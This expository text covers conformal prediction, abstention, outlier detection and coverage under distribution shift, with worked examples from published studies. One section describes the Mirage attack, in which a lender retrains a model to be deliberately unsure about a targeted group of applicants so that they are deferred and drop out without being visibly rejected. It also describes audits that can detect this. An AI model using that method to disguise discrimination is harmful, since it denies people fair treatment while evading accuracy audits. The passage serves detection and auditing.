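The three-group example is a reason to read these curves cautiously. At 90% abstention, the model abstains on almost the whole test set, so the gap on abstained questions approaches the overall gap whatever the model does. Zollo and colleagues compare methods at the same abstention rate, which removes most of this effect. They also compare averages, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel.

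A language model can also abstain partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, at each step, the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold. If the estimate were the true chance given everything written so far, it would also be calibrated when the system stops. A real estimate can be accurate on average at each step and still be miscalibrated when the system stops, because stopping depends on the earlier estimates as well as the current one.

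Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration at the moment of stopping for both models and both mathematics benchmarks they tested, so they fitted a separate isotonic regression for each threshold, using only the answers that stopped there. Because the fits are separate, a higher threshold does not always convert to a higher chance of success.

Whether miscalibration matters depends on how the user sets the threshold. A user who wants the model to abstain on a fixed share of questions only needs estimates that rank the questions well. On competition problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything and 64% when it abstained on 90%, despite being miscalibrated. But suppose a person would get half of the abandoned problems right, so the user sets the threshold at 0.50. If an estimate of 0.50 corresponds to a 35% chance of being right, the model will keep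 working on problems the person would be more likely to solve.

Davidov and colleagues could measure all this because they had complete answers and a program to grade them. When a deployed system stops an answer early, there is no final answer to check. To take the same measurements, its operator would have to let the system finish a sample of the answers it would normally stop.

### Recalibrating with reviewers' labels

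When a person decides a deferred case, they also supply a label for it. The team can group these cases by the model's confidence and replace each group's stated confidence with the share of cases where the model's top label matched the person's. If the system in the three-group example defers the last two groups, 0.75 becomes 0.65 and 0.55 becomes 0.35. With a hundred labelled cases in the lower-confidence group, the standard error of the 0.35 estimate is about five percentage points.

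With only two classes, a corrected confidence of 0.35 means the other label has a probability of 0.65. Reversing the model's answer would then make it right on 65 of 100 such inputs instead of 35. With ten classes, the top label may still be the best guess at 0.35.

If deferral depends only on confidence, a correction remains valid when the threshold changes, because accuracy at a given confidence doesn't depend on the threshold. If deferral also depends on something else, such as the scanner, the correction must be refitted whenever the deferral rule changes. In both cases, only deferred inputs get labels, which is a more serious problem when the data shift. For example, if a system defers only inputs with a confidence of 0.55, those with a confidence of 0.75 are never labeled, so the labels can't be used to detect that 0.75 is too high.

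Reviewers' mistakes also distort the correction. Suppose there are two classes and reviewers are wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the model. When the model is right on 35% of cases, its answers match the reviewers' on 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.10, or 38%. When it is right on 65%, they match on 62%. Independent mistakes pull the match rate towards one half. If reviewers see the model's answer first and tend to follow it, the match rate will be too high at every level. Labels from a later test, such as a biopsy, avoid both problems.

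### Coverage among selected cases

The scanner problem also arises with prediction sets. The conformal guarantee relies on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases. If we look only at new cases whose sets hold a single label, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, many of which would have received a different kind of set. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug candidates in which more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong, even though the permitted miss rate was 1%.

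Their remedy is to compare a selected case only with calibration cases that would have been selected in its place:

1. Apply the selection rule to the new cases, and take one that it selects.
2. Swap this case with each calibration case in turn and apply the rule again. Keep the calibration case if the rule selects it in its new position.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from the cases kept, which form the reference set.

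The swap puts the new case among the labelled ones, where the selection rule may use its label. This label is still unknown, so the procedure tries each candidate label in turn, and the reference set can differ between them.

Suppose a clinic with the nine calibration cases from earlier has decided in advance to defer every input whose top probability is 0.70 or less. Three of the nine cases are deferred, and their true labels score 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. A new input that the model splits 0.60 to 0.40 is also deferred. At a target of 75%, calibrating on all nine cases gives a threshold of 0.45 and a prediction set with only the likelier label, while calibrating on the three deferred cases gives a threshold of 0.70 and a set with both labels. At a target of 50%, the nine cases give an empty set, and the three deferred cases give a set with only the likelier label.

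Jin and Ren prove that the new sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, given that the rule selected the case. If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most the average of 1/(1 + size of the reference set). The selection rule can be almost any rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration cases. For a rule fixed in advance, like the clinic's, the method reduces to using a separate threshold for each group, as in the class-conditional approach.

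The rule can also depend on a first round of conformal sets. A system could use the first set to decide whether to defer, then send the reviewer a second set computed from the reference set. Among cases whose first set was empty, the second sets would meet the coverage target. The calculation is more complicated because swapping two cases can move the first round's threshold by one rank. Jin and Ren handle this with a shortcut that makes the second set slightly larger than necessary.

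They tested the method on predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test cases. Each prediction set was a range of days. When they selected patients whose first range spanned at most five days, as a hospital might to find predictions it can trust, the ordinary ranges missed the true length of stay too often. The new ranges were wider and had almost exactly the requested coverage.

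Selection can make ordinary sets miss more often or less often. In a test on 41,127 compounds screened against HIV, Jin and Ren selected those with the lowest or the highest predicted activity. With a cumulative-probability score, ordinary sets had too little coverage for the lowest predictions and too much for the highest. When the score was one minus the probability, the pattern was reversed. At a target of 20%, the sets built with the cumulative score were empty for the compounds with the lowest predictions, because high coverage of the others had already met the overall target.

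Calibrating on deferred inputs leaves a smaller sample. A 90% target needs at least nine reference cases, so a system that defers 5% of inputs needs about 180 calibration cases to expect that many. In two-class problems, the second set will often contain both labels, which is valid but gives the reviewer no information. The method is more useful when there are many classes and a short list can help.

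### Models made unsure on purpose

The errors in confidence discussed so far have been accidental, but an operator can also create them deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a group of applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model unsure about these applicants, so the system sends them to a slow and demanding review, which the lender can present as caution, and many give up.

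The Mirage attack retrains a trained model to predict as usual outside a chosen group, but to give the true label a probability of only ε + (1 − ε)/K inside it, where K is the number of classes. The remaining probability is split equally among the other labels. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the true label gets 0.60. It is still the most likely label, so accuracy does not fall and an accuracy audit does not detect the attack.

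| Task | Targeted group (share of data) | Accuracy in group, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap at the targeted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans (2.2%) | 93.61%; 93.73% | 0.009; 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs (8.4%) | 76.32%; 76.25% | 0.011; 0.023 | 0.092 |
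| Age group from a photograph | White men (22.9%) | 61.68%; 61.75% | 0.067; 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Object in a photograph | Willow trees (1.0%) | 91.98%; 92.15% | 0.066; 0.182 | 0.585 |

Checking calibration on deferred inputs reveals the attack. As argued at the start of this section, an honest and calibrated model is right on about 60% of the inputs it defers at a confidence of 0.60. The lender's model is right on about 94% of the targeted applicants at that confidence. The overall gap between accuracy and confidence is smaller because the model also assigns 0.60 to applicants about whom it is genuinely uncertain. If there were two of them for every targeted applicant, accuracy at that confidence would be about 71% and the gap about 0.11, close to the 0.114 in the table.

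An auditor therefore has to look at each confidence level separately. Willows make up 1% of the photographs, and changing the confidence of 1% of inputs can raise the binned ECE by at most 0.02. The measured rise was 0.116, so unless the test data contained far more willows, the retraining must also have changed the model's confidence on other photographs. A more careful attacker could leave the overall ECE almost unchanged.

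The audit must also stop the operator from inventing confidence values, without forcing it to reveal its model. Rabanser and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. The operator first commits to one model, which it cannot change afterwards. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the operator proves that each confidence value comes from the committed model. The operator then proves that the gap in every confidence bin is below a public limit, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

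For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case on a laptop, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For the age model, the estimate is 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000.

A failed audit does not prove bad intent, since models built in good faith are often miscalibrated too. A pass can also be misleading, because detection became much less reliable when the reference data contained few people from the targeted group. An operator might also hide the gap by giving the same confidence to other people on whom the model is often wrong, so that the errors cancel within the bin. Checking suspected groups separately would expose the gap, but the auditor has to know which groups to check.

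Deferred cases are a good source of reference data, because the attack causes its targets to be deferred. Reviewers' labels would show that the model's accuracy on these cases was far higher than its reported confidence. In lending, however, the true label is whether the applicant repays, and nobody observes that for applicants who gave up during the review.

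## Scores that give unfamiliar inputs an empty set

A classifier's probabilities compare the known classes with one another, so they can't show that an input is unlike all of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y for an input x is

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x).

Here p(x | y) is how densely members of class y occur around x, p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is how densely inputs of any kind occur there. Dividing by p(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, but it also removes the evidence that x is unusual. Far from all the training data, every p(x | y) is tiny, but one is usually much larger than the others, and its class gets nearly all the probability.

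Suppose two equally common classes differ in one measurement, which averages 0 in one class and 3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. An input at 3, the centre of the upper class, has a 98.9% probability of belonging to that class. An input at 10, seven standard deviations above the centre, has a probability above 99.999999%. A conformal system that uses one minus the probability as its score would give this input a single label at almost any target coverage.

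### Thresholds on typicality

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, build prediction sets from p(x | y) instead, so each label depends on how typical the input is of that class:

1. For each class, split the examples into two parts and use one part to estimate the density p(x | y).
2. Compute this density for each example in the other part. Set the class's threshold so that a share 1 − α of these examples reach it.
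3. Give a new input every label whose density threshold it reaches. If it reaches none, return an empty set.

With α = 0.05 in the example above, the prediction set includes the lower class for measurements from −1.96 to 1.96 and the upper class for measurements from 1.04 to 4.96. An input at 1.5 gets both labels and an input at 10 gets none. Two labels now indicate ambiguity and an empty set indicates an unusual input. This interpretation failed for scores based on probabilities.

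Density is hard to estimate when an input has thousands of features, but the method only needs to rank inputs correctly from typical to unusual. It also treats each class separately, so a team can add or remove a class without retraining the others.

Hechtlinger and colleagues applied the method to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They described each photograph by 2,048 features from the trained network Xception and estimated a density for each class. The class with the highest density was correct for 72.1% of photographs, compared with 79% for Xception's own predictions. The prediction sets were much less precise, averaging 2.7 labels at a target coverage of only 50%, and 25.2% of them were empty. The minimum-probability sets that Wang and colleagues tested on ImageNet averaged 2.3 labels at 95% coverage, though with a different network.

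The outlier tests were small. All 100 images of random noise received empty sets at α = 0.01, but a simple confidence cutoff would probably have caught them too, because Inception-v4, an ordinary classifier, gave its top label for them an average probability of only 8%. Eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock were a harder test, because Inception-v4 gave seven of them a label such as "spider web" or "poncho" with a probability above 50%. All eleven received empty sets at α = 0.5. A photograph of a boxing match, a sport missing from ImageNet, received an empty set only when α was at least 0.55. At these values of α, about a quarter or more of ordinary ImageNet photographs also received empty sets.

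Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested 200 photographs altered to fool a classifier. Some attacks targeted a particular wrong class, which required large changes to the image. At 50% target coverage, most of these images received empty sets, and the wrong class appeared in at most 9.5% of sets. Other attacks made the smallest change that would cause any error. For these images, the wrong class appeared in about 38% of sets and the true class in about 50%, the rate expected for unaltered images.

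### Learning from unlabelled test data

Estimating each class's density separately ignores what distinguishes the classes. If only one of ten measurements separates two classes, the other nine dominate the density estimate and many inputs get both labels. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, propose BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), which avoids this problem. It needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which may contain the known classes in new proportions and an unknown share of outliers.

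For each known class k, BCOPS trains an ordinary two-way classifier to distinguish that class's training examples from the test batch. Ideally, the classifier's output is

v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_test(x)),

where f_k is the density of class k and f_test is the density of the batch. Suppose the batch is one third class 1, one third class 2 and one third outliers, and the three groups do not overlap. Around members of class 1, the batch is a third as dense as the class, so v₁ = 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Around the outliers, class 1 has no density and v₁ = 0.

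BCOPS splits both the training data and the test batch in half, trains the classifiers on one half and builds prediction sets for the other, then swaps the halves. For each class, it ranks the test input's score against the scores of held-out examples of that class, and omits the label if the score falls roughly in the lowest fraction α. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α within each class, even if the classifiers are poor. With good classifiers and large samples, the average set size over the test batch is also close to the smallest that this coverage allows.

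Guan and Tibshirani simulated inputs with ten measurements, where the two known classes differed mainly in the first measurement and the outliers in the second. They set the target at 95% for each class and compared BCOPS with density sets and with sets based on class probabilities.

| Score | Outliers given an empty set | Known inputs given only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 46% | 57% |
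| Class probability | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The class probabilities missed most outliers because the second measurement does not help separate the known classes from each other. BCOPS used that measurement because it helps separate each class from the test batch.

In the handwritten digit test, the training data contained the digits 0 to 5 and the test batch contained 0 to 9. BCOPS again rejected unknown digits best, but it did slightly worse than class probabilities on known digits. Density sets did worst on both, so the features that separate known digits must also have helped to detect new ones.

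The most impressive result came from computer network traffic records. The training data contained normal connections and two kinds of attack, and about 3.5% of the test connections were attacks of other kinds. An ordinary random forest classified more than half of these new attacks as normal. At α = 0.0005, BCOPS gave 97.3% of them an empty set and correctly labelled 99.94% of connections of known types. Based on the published figures, about 8,580 new attacks and 140 connections of known types received empty sets, so about 98% of the empty sets were for new attacks.

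BCOPS learned from thousands of unlabelled examples of the new attacks. A clinic that decides on one patient at a time has no such batch, and even in a large batch, one strange patient gives the classifiers almost nothing to learn from. Guan and Tibshirani leave the case of a single new input to future work.

### Estimating how many outliers the system catches

Guan and Tibshirani also estimate the share of outliers that receive an empty set, without knowing which inputs are outliers:

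detection rate ≈ (empty sets − empty sets expected from known classes) / (all inputs − estimated inputs from known classes).

The training data show how often each known class gets an empty set. The method estimates the size of each class in the batch using regions where that class is common, assuming that no outliers fall there. The share of the batch in each region then depends only on the class proportions, which the method finds by solving linear equations. On the handwritten digits, the estimated detection rates were reasonably close to the true ones.

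The assumption fails for outliers that resemble a known class. Suppose a batch has 900 known inputs and 100 outliers, 40 of which look exactly like members of a known class. Known inputs and lookalikes get an empty set 5% of the time, and the other 60 outliers always do. The batch has 45 + 2 + 60 = 107 empty sets. The method counts the lookalikes as known inputs, so it attributes 47 empty sets to 940 known inputs and the remaining 60 to 60 outliers. This gives an estimated detection rate of 100%, but the true rate is 62%, because 62 of the 100 outliers got empty sets.

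### Wrong labels in the training data

BCOPS can lose much of its ability to detect outliers when some training labels are wrong. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, de Farias and de Castro (2025) replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, in two simulations and on handwritten digits. Coverage mostly stayed near or above the 95% target, but the share of outliers with empty sets dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise, then recovered as the noise increased.

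The class thresholds are a likely explanation. With six known digits and 6% noise, 5% of the training examples labelled "3" are other digits. At a 95% target, the threshold excludes only the lowest-scoring 5% of examples, so with any more noise it falls among the mislabelled ones. With 10% noise, an ideal classifier given a batch with equal numbers of all ten digits would score true 3s at about 0.90, other known digits at 0.14, and unknown digits at 0. The threshold drops from about 0.90 to 0.14, and a real classifier can easily fail to distinguish 0.14 from 0. At 50% noise, the other known digits score 0.45, so unknown digits are easier to separate again. But most known digits now pass every class's threshold, so their sets hold many labels. De Farias and de Castro suspected this because coverage rose slightly as they added noise.

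### False alarms and missed outliers

As shown earlier, empty sets can't be more common than misses. With class-conditional coverage, this limit also holds within each known class k:

P(empty set | class k) ≤ P(set lacks label k | class k) ≤ α.

At most a share α of each known class therefore gets an empty set, on average over calibration sets. Because the limit holds within each class, it also holds if the mix of classes changes, for example when a hospital starts to see twice as many cases of one disease. The cases within each class must still look the same as before.

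The false alarm rate can come close to this limit. When Hechtlinger and colleagues classified photographs of celebrities as male or female, nearly every prediction set that missed the true label was empty, so the share of empty sets was close to α.

Conformal prediction does not guarantee that outliers will get empty sets. Suppose a new disease produces exactly the same scans as a known one. At most a share α of its patients can then receive empty sets, whatever score the system uses. Any guarantee of detection must therefore assume something about how outliers differ from familiar inputs.

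Even a system that detects most outliers can produce mainly false alarms. Suppose 1% of inputs are outliers, and the system gives an empty set to 80% of them and to 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 80 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs get empty sets, so about 14% of the 575 empty sets mark true outliers. Reviewing 575 cases to find 80 of the 100 outliers may still be worthwhile, but a reviewer who assumes that every empty set marks an outlier will be wrong about six times out of seven. For half of the empty sets to mark true outliers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% with no loss of detection.

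An 80% detection rate is realistic for some tasks and far too optimistic for others. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, tested image classifiers on unfamiliar images of the same general kind as the training data. They compared ordinary training with a method that adds artificial outliers just outside each known class, using a score computed from the size of the network's raw outputs. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images detected when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

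| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Training with artificial outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each in its own colour | Digits in the wrong colours | 67.5% | 99% |
| Dog breeds | Similar breeds | 20% | 100% |
| Intact industrial objects | Defective objects | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Retinas with and without diabetic disease | Retinas with other diseases | 18.5% | 27% |

If 1% of patients had one of the other eye diseases, a detection rate of 18.5% would mean that fewer than 4% of the flagged patients had one.

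Karzanov and Detyniecki also tried a rule that flags an input when its largest class p-value is low, which is equivalent to flagging empty sets. They measured the chance that the rule ranked an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one. On the coloured digits, this chance was as high as 0.99. On the dog breeds, two versions of the rule scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and another scored 0.02. They suspect that the calibration sets were too small, since the familiar breeds had only 1,394 training images in total.

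At α = 0.05, a class with fewer than 19 calibration images stays in every prediction set, so a single such class prevents all empty sets. This could explain a result of 0.50, but not 0.02. A result of 0.02 means that the familiar dogs nearly always ranked as more unusual than the unfamiliar ones, which could happen if the score had the wrong sign.

### Testing for outliers first

A separate test can check whether an input is familiar before the system builds a prediction set. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) train a model on familiar data alone to score how unusual an input is. Using only familiar calibration cases, they then compute a conformal p-value as before, but for the input itself instead of a candidate label.

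Suppose the system flags an input as an outlier when its p-value is at or below α₁, and gives every other input a prediction set with a permitted miss rate of α₂. If an input comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance that it is flagged is at most α₁. It therefore passes the test and has its true label in the set with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂. A team could allow 1% for the outlier test and 9% for the sets and still keep 90% coverage. It can then choose the number of outlier alarms separately from the size of the prediction sets.

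In a large batch, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) describes this as the basic approach it builds on.

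The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration cases. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery limit holds anyway. But the dependence invalidates some other tests, such as Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. In large samples with three test inputs for every calibration case, Fisher's test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

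In the batch of 10,000 inputs with 100 outliers, a 10% false discovery limit would make at least about 90% of flags correct on average, compared with 14% for the empty sets. But the procedure can flag 89 inputs only if their p-values are all at most 0.00089. An outlier would have to look more unusual than about 99.9% of familiar inputs instead of 95%, so the system would probably detect fewer than 80 of the 100.

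The calibration set may also be too small for the procedure to flag anything. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 calibration cases, a batch of 1,000 and a 10% limit. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, so the procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains ten outliers, the procedure finds them all with a perfect score. If it contains five, the procedure finds only 3.1% of them on average, even with a perfect score, because five familiar inputs would also need extremely small p-values. With 2,000 calibration cases and a perfect score, it could find all five.

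Hennhöfer and Preisach also find that scores can be equally good overall at ranking outliers above familiar inputs but differ by tens of percentage points in the share of outliers they detect. That share depends on how many outliers rank above nearly all familiar inputs. Whether the procedure flags an input also depends on the rest of the batch, so the same patient scan could trigger a warning one day and not another.

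*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the false discovery rate is an average over possible datasets. If no flags are false in half of all batches and 20% are false in the other half, the rate is 10%, but a team working with one of the worse batches has twice that share of false flags.

The false-alarm guarantee for a single input is also an average over calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases and a permitted rate of 10%, the formula from Bates and colleagues gives about a one in 18 chance that the actual rate exceeds 15%. They offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes outliers harder to detect. With 1,000 calibration cases, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so in Hennhöfer and Preisach's example the procedure would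 have to flag at least 46 inputs instead of ten.

### Larger sets as a warning

Another approach gives unfamiliar inputs more labels instead of none. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, use the network's raw outputs, called logits, before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. Their measure, the negative free energy, keeps this information:

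−F(x) = log(sum of e^logit over all classes).

Negative energy tends to be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. In one example, a network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for one image and 0.998 for another. It was right about the first image, but it ranked the second image's true label 27th. The negative energies were 32.49 and 14.08, which separated the two images much more clearly than the probabilities did.

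The method multiplies every label's nonconformity score by roughly the input's negative energy, then sets the conformal threshold as usual. The coverage guarantee still holds for familiar inputs. An input with a low negative energy has lower scores, so more labels pass the threshold. If the threshold is 25, it equals a threshold of 0.77 on the original scores for the image with a negative energy of 32.49, and 1.78 for the other image.

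Akhavan Attar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used scene images from Places365 as unfamiliar inputs. They scaled the cumulative-probability score (APS) and two variants, RAPS and SAPS, that penalise lower-ranked labels. The table shows the average number of labels before and after scaling.

| Score | Target coverage | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
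|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 90% | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.18 → 86.76 |
| RAPS | 90% | 3.13 → 3.13 | 3.70 → 5.53 |
| SAPS | 90% | 2.87 → 2.87 | 3.78 → 5.55 |
| APS | 95% | 6.91 → 6.49 | 14.91 → 93.40 |
| RAPS | 95% | 8.17 → 6.18 | 8.95 → 9.05 |
| SAPS | 95% | 7.47 → 5.94 | 8.82 → 9.53 |

APS sets probably grow so much because the original APS scores never exceed 1. Once an input's effective threshold passes 1, as with the 1.78 above, all 100 labels enter the set. The penalties in RAPS and SAPS let their scores exceed 1, so low-ranked labels can still be left out. With those two scores, the average set was only a few labels larger for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

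Akhavan Attar and colleagues argue that users can take either an empty set or a large set as a warning, while a small set for an unfamiliar input gives them false confidence. This is right for a system that acts only on single labels, because it would defer empty and large sets but act on a wrong single label. The most useful measure for such a system is how many unfamiliar inputs still get one label, which average set size doesn't show. For example, if a quarter of the sets hold one label and the rest hold seven, the average is still 5.5.

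The difference between empty and large sets matters to the person who receives the case. If the input belongs to none of the known classes, a large set wrongly implies that one of its labels is correct. A familiar but difficult input can also get a large set, so the reviewer can't tell from its size whether to choose between the labels or look beyond them. With only two classes, any borderline case gets the largest possible set, so a system that chooses between two diagnoses could return the same two labels for a difficult X-ray and a photograph of a dog. An empty set contains no wrong labels, although an ambiguous input can also get an empty set if the score is based on probabilities.

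## What prediction sets do when the data shift

The coverage guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration set. A new hospital or scanner can break this condition for every input, but the system keeps using the threshold it computed from the old scores. Coverage on the new data is then the share of true labels that score at or below that threshold, which can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

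The size of the loss depends on how far the scores have moved. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of true-label scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Scoring at or below the threshold is one such event, so

coverage on new data ≥ coverage on old data − d.

Measuring d takes true labels from the new population, and anyone who has those can measure coverage directly.

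A loss of coverage is most dangerous when it produces wrong single labels, because no person reviews them. In a two-class system that returns no empty sets, every miss is a wrong single label. When a shift makes the model less confident, more cases go to people, which is safe but takes more of their time. The number of deferrals may not change if the model becomes wrong but stays confident.

### Prostate biopsies from other laboratories

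The 2022 prostate study was an early test of this problem. Olsson and colleagues trained their networks on 6,951 biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial and calibrated on another 837, with separate thresholds for benign and cancerous tissue. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the system deferred 22% and made one error.

A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 calibration cases in each class, but there were only 471 benign and 366 cancerous ones. With so few, the standard formula would have put both labels in every prediction set. Olsson and colleagues apparently left the new case out of the count when they computed p-values, which makes the largest calibration score in each class the threshold. The expected miss rates are then one in 472 for benign tissue and one in 367 for cancer, or about two misses in this test. The test had one error, which is consistent with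 that, but the calibration set was too small to guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%.

The team isolated the effect of the scanner by using 449 biopsies that had each been scanned on two machines. When they trained on images from one machine and tested on images from the other, the miss rate exceeded α at every setting. The guarantee also failed on 330 biopsies from another Swedish laboratory and on 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway. A statistical test comparing new predictions with those on the calibration set could detect the change with 49 biopsies from the new scanner, and with 10 and 12 from the two laboratories.

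The last test set contained 179 biopsies of unusual tissue, either rare cancers or benign tissue that resembles cancer. The system deferred 143 of them (80%) and made three errors, compared with 44 without conformal prediction. Three errors among the 36 biopsies it accepted is a rate of 8.3%, about 50 times the rate on ordinary biopsies. Every deferral came from a two-label set rather than an empty one, although Olsson and colleagues describe empty sets as the typical sign of an input very different from the training data.

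### A change of clinic or of class frequency

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) criticise the practice of accepting only single-label sets to improve accuracy, citing the prostate study. They argue that conformal prediction gives no control over the error rate among those sets. That claim is too strong for two classes, because the formula given earlier links the error rate to α and the mix of sets. But the formula assumes exchangeability, so it gives no guarantee in a new laboratory.

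In one study, researchers trained networks on images from three of the five clinics in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images with and without tumours. Accuracy at those three clinics was 97.6%. After calibration with 1,000 images, coverage met its target on new images from the same clinics but fell below it on images from the other two.

They then resampled images from the original clinics so that only the proportions of the two classes changed, and coverage failed again. Overall coverage is the average of each class's coverage, weighted by how common the class is. Suppose a system covers 95% of a common class and 45% of a rare one. If the rare class makes up 10% of cases, coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. If it grows to half of all cases, coverage drops to 70%, although the model recognises each class as well as before.

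In a test on seven kinds of skin lesion, Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage was above the target for harmless moles, the most common class, and below it for every other class, including melanoma. Class-conditional thresholds prevent this imbalance, but they require enough calibration cases in each class.

### Confident and mostly wrong

The kidney study shows that a high rate of single-label prediction sets can mean little. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease, using 400 patient records from a hospital in India (279 for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing). The second cohort was 97 patients from a Boston hospital. The target coverage was 90%.

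| Model | First test set: coverage; single-label sets | Second cohort: coverage; single-label sets | Wrong single-label answers, second cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3%; 93.4% | 23.7%; 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 96.7%; 96.7% | 20.6%; 80.4% | 74% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 96.7%; 96.7% | 22.7%; 47.4% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8%; 91.8% | 21.6%; 93.8% | 77% |
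| Naive Bayes | 98.4%; 100% | 24.7%; 99.0% | 75% |

We can calculate the last column from the other figures because no set in the second cohort held two labels. A clinic using logistic regression would have deferred nobody and given 74 of the 97 patients a wrong answer. The number of right answers, 23, equals the number of patients who had the disease, as it would if the model had labelled everyone as diseased.

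The fall in disease frequency from 62.5% to 23.7%, which Eniolade names as the most direct cause, can't be the whole explanation. The models' ability to rank patients with the disease above those without it went from perfect to little better than chance, and a change in frequency alone does not affect that ability. The second hospital did not routinely record seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the first dataset. But creatinine was available as an input, and the diagnoses in the second cohort came from a formula based on creatinine, so the near-chance ranking suggests that something else in the transferred data distorted the models' predictions.

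The samples are also small. With 97 patients, a coverage of 23.7% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is too little to explain the collapse, but the best and worst models differ by only four patients. Logistic regression's 80.3% coverage on the first test set could also be bad luck, since with 60 calibration and 61 test cases, a shortfall that large has about a 6% chance of occurring even when the method works as intended. The second cohort is a public sample meant for software development, and Eniolade presents it as a stress test, not an estimate of performance in any real clinic.

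The empty sets would have given a partial warning without any labels. Under exchangeability, at most about 10% of sets should be empty at this target. An operator could have noticed that 53% of XGBoost's sets and 20% of the random forest's were empty. For the other three models, the share was between 0% and 6%, so nothing would have looked wrong. The label-free estimate described earlier would have put logistic regression's error rate at 10%.

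### A tenth of the coverage missing

A milder shift can be harder to notice. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, used gene activity to sort pancreatic tumours into two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. They developed the classifier on 140 tumours from one collection and tested it on 150 from another. Class-conditional sets with a 95% coverage target contained the correct subtype for only 84.7% of the test tumours. The system deferred one tumour and gave 22 of the other 149 the wrong subtype. Two other conformal methods gave nearly the same result. A fourth, which reuses the data through cross-validation, covered only 78.0% and deferred 4.7%.

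Yasar and colleagues conclude that the shift was the main cause, but the calibration set was also far too small. It had 21 tumours, nine of them in the smaller class, and a 95% target needs at least 19 in each class. The standard formula would have returned both labels every time. Their formula uses an ordinary quantile, without the "+1", so it returned single labels that the data could not support. With 70 calibration tumours, coverage at the same target rose to 93.3%, and the system deferred 20% of cases. At a 90% target, coverage was still only 82.0%, so a shift probably did contribute.

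Some of the errors may be in the reference labels. The labels came from a gene signature that compares each tumour with others in its own collection, and a second published method agreed with them on only 70.7% of the test tumours.

### The same shift, very different damage

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight prediction tasks that went through the same disruption, using a company's supply-chain records from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July, and tested them on later records. The target coverage was 90%, and each figure below averages 50 models that differ only in their random seed.

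| What the model predicts | Classes | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
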